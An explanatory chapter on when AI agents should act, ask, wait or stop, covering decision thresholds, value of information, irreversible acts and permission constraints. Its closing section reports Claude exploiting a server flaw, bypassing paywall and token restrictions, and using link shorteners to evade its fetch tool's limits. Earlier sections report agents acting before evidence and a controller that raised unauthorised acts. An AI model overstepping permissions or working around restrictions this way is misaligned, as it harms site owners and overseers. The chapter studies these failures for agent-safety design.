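In most of the examples so far, the agent's goal was to answer correctly, and a tool was useful only if it improved the answer. When an agent refunds an order, the transfer of money is itself the outcome. The agent can't ignore a mistaken refund the way it could ignore a useless search result.

Good's theorem covers only calls that change nothing except what the agent knows, so it doesn't help an agent decide whether to issue a refund. Somebody has to judge how good it is for the customer to have the money and how bad it is if the wrong person gets it, because the gain from a refund isn't a rise in the chance of a right answer. An agent can still compare expected utilities, but it is often unsure what its user wants, and even when it is sure, it may not have permission to act.

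### Acting on a guess about what the user wants

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz worked out how sure a program should be before it acts for someone. His example was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email software. LookOut read each message the user opened, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

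The user either wants the action or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't, so Horvitz assigns a utility from 0 to 1 to each of four outcomes. Suppose a customer tells a shop's agent that they may not need their order after all, and the agent has to decide whether to cancel it. The utilities might be:

| | Customer wants to cancel | Customer wants the order |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cancels | 1 | 0 |
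| Agent does nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the customer wants to cancel, the expected utilities are:

Cancel: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Do nothing: p × 0.4 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − 0.6p

These are equal when p is 0.625, so the agent should cancel only if it is more than 62.5% sure.

More generally, write B for the benefit of a wanted action compared with doing nothing, and H for the harm of an unwanted one. The agent should act when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which gives the threshold:

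p > H / (H + B)

In the example, B is 0.6 and H is 1. Opening a calendar that nobody asked for does much less harm, because the user can close it. If H is 0.1 and B is still 0.6, the threshold falls to about 0.14. An agent that is 50% sure should therefore open the calendar but leave the order alone.

The threshold depends on the circumstances. Horvitz notes that an unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold, and that failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it. LookOut's users could enter their own utilities or set a threshold directly, which implies a judgment about utilities. A threshold of 0.90, for instance, implies that an unwanted action does nine times as much harm as a wanted one does good.

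### Asking first

Horvitz then adds a third option, which is to ask the user. Suppose asking reduces utility by c, and the user always answers correctly. The agent will then do the right thing in either case, so in the example asking is worth 1 − c. Comparing this with the other two options gives two thresholds:

- The agent should ask instead of doing nothing when p > c / B.
- It should act without asking when p > 1 − c / H.

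If c is 0.1, the agent should do nothing when p is below about 0.17, ask when p is between 0.17 and 0.90, and cancel the order without asking when p is above 0.90. Being able to ask raises the confidence the agent needs to cancel from 0.625 to 0.90. If a mistaken cancellation did ten times as much harm, the agent would need a confidence of 0.99. In the original example, asking is never worthwhile if c exceeds 0.375, whatever the agent's confidence.

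When LookOut couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it displayed the whole week instead of guessing. A partial action like this has a low H, so the agent can take it even when its confidence is too low to justify the full action.

A language model usually has many possible questions and actions to choose from. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for choosing, which treats the user as the tool and calculates the value of information for each of a few candidate questions. The model itself estimates how likely the user is to want each thing, how likely each answer is, and how each answer would change the first set of probabilities. The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds the cost of asking, and repeats the process after the reply. If no question's value exceeds its cost, the agent acts. Each question has a fixed set of answers, such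 as yes and no, so that the model can work through all of them.

Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models guessed animals, diagnosed patients, recommended flights and shopped online for users whose requests left out important details. The researchers compared the method with asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide, and asking until the model's confidence reached a threshold. By their count, it matched or beat the best of these alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

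They also varied the cost of a question in a combined guessing task, where a correct animal was worth 1 and a correct diagnosis 10. Gemini's results were:

| Cost per question | Best alternative | Its score | Score of the method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | Ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
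| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | Ask nothing | 0 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

The comparison gives the alternatives an advantage, because the researchers picked the best settings for each cost after seeing the results. No single threshold did best at every cost, and the method needed no tuning. But the method did worse than the alternatives at the two highest costs, and in the last row it also did worse than an agent that never asked anything.

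The method looks only one question ahead. If its probabilities are accurate, the only error this can cause is stopping too early, so it can't explain the last row. Gemini therefore probably overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diagnoses, where the stakes were ten times as high. They also assign the same penalty to every question, although a user may mind the tenth much more than the first.

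### When the answer wouldn't matter

An agent can sometimes tell that it doesn't need to ask without using any probabilities. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the example of a group choosing an apartment, where the agent doesn't know how one person ranks two of the options. If the same apartment is best for the group under either ranking, the agent should choose it. Their rule has three parts:

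- If one action is acceptable under every preference that fits what the users have said, the agent should take it.
- If there is an acceptable action for each possible preference but none that suits them all, the agent should ask.
- If no action meets the users' requirements, asking about preferences won't help, so the agent should propose the smallest permitted change to the requirements.

Li and colleagues tested four models on 4,320 tasks that involved apartments, meetings, dividing objects and matching pairs. GPT-6 Astra was right 92.6% of the time about whether to act, ask or propose a change. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where the model should simply have acted, as were 468 of Claude Sonnet 5's 551 errors.

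Some of this tendency came from the wording of the instructions. Each pair of tasks had one that called for action and one that didn't. In a separate test with 540 pairs, GPT-6 Astra got both tasks right in 76.7% of pairs under the original instructions and in 98.3% when the instructions specified what each kind of response had to contain.

The rule is the same as maximizing expected utility when asking has no downside (c = 0). Horvitz's second threshold is then 1, so the agent should act without asking only if no answer could change its choice. This is sensible when a mistake would do great harm. For an everyday request, it leads to too many questions, because the agent has to ask about a preference that only one user in a thousand holds.

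### Acts that can't be undone

Waiting, like asking, is a way to learn more before acting. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop an area of wilderness when nobody yet knows how much the wilderness is worth. Development is irreversible, but preserved land can still be developed later. Preserving it therefore has extra value, because people may learn more before they commit. The OECD calls this quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

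Suppose an agent manages a company's storage and is considering whether to delete an archive. Deleting it saves $30 a day for two days. There is a 20% chance that somebody will need the archive tomorrow, and losing it would then cost $200. The agent will find out tomorrow morning whether anybody needs it. Its options are:

| Plan | Expected saving | Expected loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete today | $60 | $40 | $20 |
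| Keep on both days | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Keep today, then delete tomorrow if nobody needs it | $24 | $0 | $24 |

An agent that compares only the first two plans will delete the archive. It should wait, because it can then delete the archive only in the 80% of cases where that does no harm. If it waited but learned nothing overnight, it should still keep the archive tomorrow, because deleting it then would save $30 at an expected loss of $40. The chance to learn is therefore worth $24 to an agent that waits.

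Arrow and Fisher's result holds for an agent that maximises expected dollars and has no dislike of risk. The agent makes a mistake only if it leaves waiting off its list of options. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) relates the idea to later work on business investment, where a firm that can't recover its money may gain by waiting a period to learn about future returns.

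Waiting isn't always right, however. If the agent would learn nothing new tomorrow, it should delete the archive today. Even if the news will come tomorrow, the agent should delete the archive today if the chance that somebody needs it is below about 18%, because waiting gives up a day's saving.

The developer can also make the act reversible. Suppose the agent can move the archive to a recycle bin, which saves the same storage fees, and restore it for $5 if somebody needs it. The expected value of doing this today is $30 + 0.8 × $30 − 0.2 × $5 = $53. That is $29 more than the expected value of waiting, so the developer could pay up to $29 for the recycle bin.

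### Acts that succeed without evidence

An agent can also act too soon and still get the right result. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to refund a duplicate charge. The agent might look up the details of one charge and then refund another for the same amount. If the second charge was a duplicate, the refund is correct and will pass any test that checks only the final result, even though nothing the agent had read showed that the refund was justified.

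Lin and colleagues wrote 656 test cases in areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. In most of them, a program checks whether the agent had obtained each necessary fact, about the right person or item, before it acted. They tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each with two programs for running its tool calls, which gave ten combinations.

In cases that called for exactly one state-changing action, agents that acted did so before the evidence was complete 37.0% to 66.9% of the time, depending on the combination. When they waited for the evidence, they acted correctly at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten combinations and 83% of the time in the other.

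The researchers also made a decisive record unavailable in 43 cases and ran three of the combinations on them. The agents still acted in about half of the runs. In nearly all of those runs, they had called the tool that should have supplied the record. Warning them that missing evidence doesn't mean an action is safe had no clear effect. When the requester said somebody had already checked the missing record, the agents acted less often, in 14% to 23% of runs. Perhaps the claim drew their attention to the missing record.

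By expected utility, most of these early actions were probably mistakes too. Suppose an agent is 97% sure that a charge is a duplicate, a wrong refund loses $50, and looking up the record costs one cent. Refunding without looking has an expected loss of $1.50, so the agent should look first. If it is 99.99% sure, the expected loss is half a cent and the lookup isn't worth its cost. Under Lin and colleagues' standard, an agent that skipped the lookup would still fail.

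The stricter standard is easier to verify in that case, because other people can check what the agent read before it acted but can't easily check whether its 99.99% estimate was well calibrated. However, somebody has to list in advance the facts that each action depends on, which is practical for refunds but harder for open-ended work.

### Weighing success, cost and unauthorised acts

The controller in *Agents' Last Doubt*, which is separate from the language model, brings asking, searching and acting into a single calculation. At each decision, it chooses among four options:

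- Ask the user for missing information.
- Search, which reads information and changes nothing.
- Make a change that the agent can undo.
- Make a change that it can't undo.

The controller picks the option with the highest value of:

s − λ × c − η × r

Here s is the chance of completing the task, c is the cost of the interaction, and r is the risk of a critical error, meaning an irreversible act without the required authorisation. The weight η (eta) converts r into units of task value, as λ does for c. The researchers set both weights to 1.

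To train the controller, they saved the state of a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points from 378 tasks. At each point, they made a copy for every available option, forced the agent to take that option for one turn, and then let it finish the task in its own way. This produced 3,115 outcomes:

| First step | Outcomes | Share with a critical error |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 1,028 | 4.3% |
| Search | 1,008 | 4.8% |
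| Reversible change | 861 | 3.4% |
| Irreversible change | 218 | 3.7% |

An agent that asked could still make a critical error, because it then carried on alone and could act without authorisation. The rows don't show which option is safest, since irreversible changes were available at only about a fifth of the decision points.

On the types of task it had trained on, the controller raised utility modestly, by 0.009 out of a possible 0.111, compared with always taking the single option that was best overall. On 89 new families of tasks, it had no advantage at choosing between options. It almost never chose to ask the user. In 24 pairs of tasks, a tool could supply the missing fact in one version, and only the user knew it in the other. The controller preferred to look for the fact with a tool in both versions of every pair.

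The researchers also let the controller guide agents through whole tasks. When it could step in at any point, it overrode 93% of the agent's decisions, and the agent's score fell by 0.071. They then added a rule that permanently returns control to the agent once the controller has proposed the same option three times in a row. With this rule, scores rose by 0.022 to 0.058 in four settings, although the particular tasks in the test could explain the gain in at least three of them.

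Critical errors also became more common in all three settings with detailed figures. In one, they rose by 2.2 percentage points while measured task progress rose by 5.6. An agent with η set to 1 would accept that exchange because it treats an unauthorised act as no worse than a failed task. The researchers describe the result as an improvement in competence but not in safety.

### One run per option

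Each of the 3,115 outcomes comes from a single run. The researchers used the setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's answers, but when they repeated the process three times, the best option changed at 345 of 725 decision points, or nearly half. A single label is therefore unreliable, but the data still contain some information, because the controller's average advantage on familiar tasks was similar each time.

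Relying on a single run is riskiest when the harm is rare. If an action has a 4% chance of causing a critical error, one run will miss the error 96% of the time. A researcher would need 74 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Training the controller to rank the options can make this worse. The researchers prove that their ranking method may favour the option that wins more often, even if it is worse on average. Suppose committing beats asking by 0.1 in 89% of runs and loses by 0.9 in the other 11%. Committing is worse by 0.01 on average, but the method would still favour it. Many risky acts have this pattern of frequent small savings and occasional large losses.

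### What the penalty decides

Suppose an agent can commit to an irreversible act, which completes the task with probability 0.90 and has a 0.04 risk of being unauthorised. Or it can ask first, which completes the task with probability 0.85, costs 0.10 and carries no such risk. With λ at 1, asking is worth 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75, and committing is worth 0.90 − 0.04η:

| Penalty weight η | Commit | Ask | Better option |
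|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.75 | Commit |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.75 | Commit |
| 3.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Equal |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.75 | Ask |

Over 1,000 tasks, an agent that always commits completes 50 more tasks and avoids 100 units of disutility from asking, but it also performs 40 unauthorised acts. Whether that is acceptable depends on η, the number of failed tasks that are as bad as one unauthorised act. The data can't determine whether η should be 2 or 5.

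The best choice is also sensitive to the estimate of risk. With η at 5, an agent that believes the risk is 0.02 instead of 0.04 will value committing at 0.80 and go ahead. Raising η doesn't remove this problem, because even with η at 100, the agent would still commit if it estimated the risk at 0.001.

### Permission as a constraint

One response is to rule out unauthorised acts instead of penalising them. The agent then maximises s − λc over only the options it has permission for, so the calculation no longer includes η.

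If acting without permission only incurs a penalty in the agent's utility function, a sufficiently valuable task always justifies it. Suppose completing the task in the last example were worth 10 instead of 1. With η at 5, committing would be worth 9.0 − 0.2 = 8.8 and asking would be worth 8.4, so the agent would stop asking because the task had become more important to its user. But the permission may belong to somebody else, such as the owner of a bank account, who gains nothing from the user's success and isn't compensated by the agent's penalty.

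A constraint can also be easier to apply than a penalty for unauthorised acts. To apply the penalty, the agent has to estimate the risk that an act is unauthorised, and it has a reason to favour low estimates if they let it finish the task. If the constraint is that the user must approve a particular payment, ordinary software can check this without an estimate.

The usual reply is that an absolute constraint gives no guidance when every option carries some risk. Suppose asking also has a 0.001 chance of leading to an unauthorised act, because the user might misread the question. A rule that the risk must be zero then excludes both asking and committing. Doing nothing isn't safe either if, for example, the agent is supposed to stop a fraudulent payment before midnight.

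There are two obvious ways to soften the rule. The first is to have the agent always choose the option with the lowest risk and consider other things only to break ties. But it would then ask the user a fifth question even if that only reduced the risk from 0.00011 to 0.00010. The second is to accept any risk below a limit, such as 0.01. But somebody has to choose the limit, as they had to choose η, and small risks add up. An agent that takes 100 independent acts, each with a 0.01 risk of being unauthorised, has a 63% chance of at least one unauthorised act.

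The reply is strongest against constraints on outcomes, which an agent can never fully control. A constraint on procedure avoids much of this difficulty. An agent can always follow the rule "don't send a payment unless there is a recorded approval for that payment", because it can always decline to send the payment. The user may still have approved a payment by mistake, but the agent doesn't have to weigh that risk each time. In the fraud example, the bank could authorise the agent in advance to freeze suspicious payments.

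In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose that software check for three gaps before each call: a required detail is missing, the agent hasn't confirmed something the call depends on, or the call would have a major effect and the user hasn't approved that exact step. If the software finds a gap, it blocks the call and sends the agent to ask, check or hand over to a person. They argue that a written policy, tied to particular tools, should define which effects are major, so that the model doesn't have to infer this from the wording of a request.

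In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven model families, these checks blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions. Usability in scenarios where the agent had authorisation was between 75% and 92%, so the checks also hindered some legitimate work. Developers can make them stricter or looser. They weigh safety against usefulness when they write the policy, and the agent doesn't reweigh them for each task.

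### Working around a restriction

A constraint on one tool may not prevent the effect that the developer wanted to prevent. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model, Claude, took actions on real websites that nobody had intended. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. The cases fall into four groups:

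- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have.
- It got around a restriction on data that required a fee or an access token.
- It used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages.

Anthropic says the cases found so far had minimal real-world effects, and considers them much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

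The last two groups show that reading can also need permission. A call that reads data behind a fee gathers information without changing the data, but the agent may still have no right to make it. A developer who requires confirmation only before state-changing calls would miss such cases.

They also show how a restriction can fail if an agent treats it as an obstacle. Under the calling rule, a blocked route is an option that no longer works, so the agent moves on to the next best one. If that is a link shortener that reaches the same page, the agent should use it unless the utility function penalizes it or a constraint forbids it. Anthropic's descriptions don't establish that Claude made any such calculation, but an agent that did would need to know what the restriction was for and that it should sometimes stop with the task unfinished.

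Developers can also enforce a limit outside the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. After the October cases, Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. That protects real websites from those tests, but the tests can no longer show how Claude behaves on the live web.
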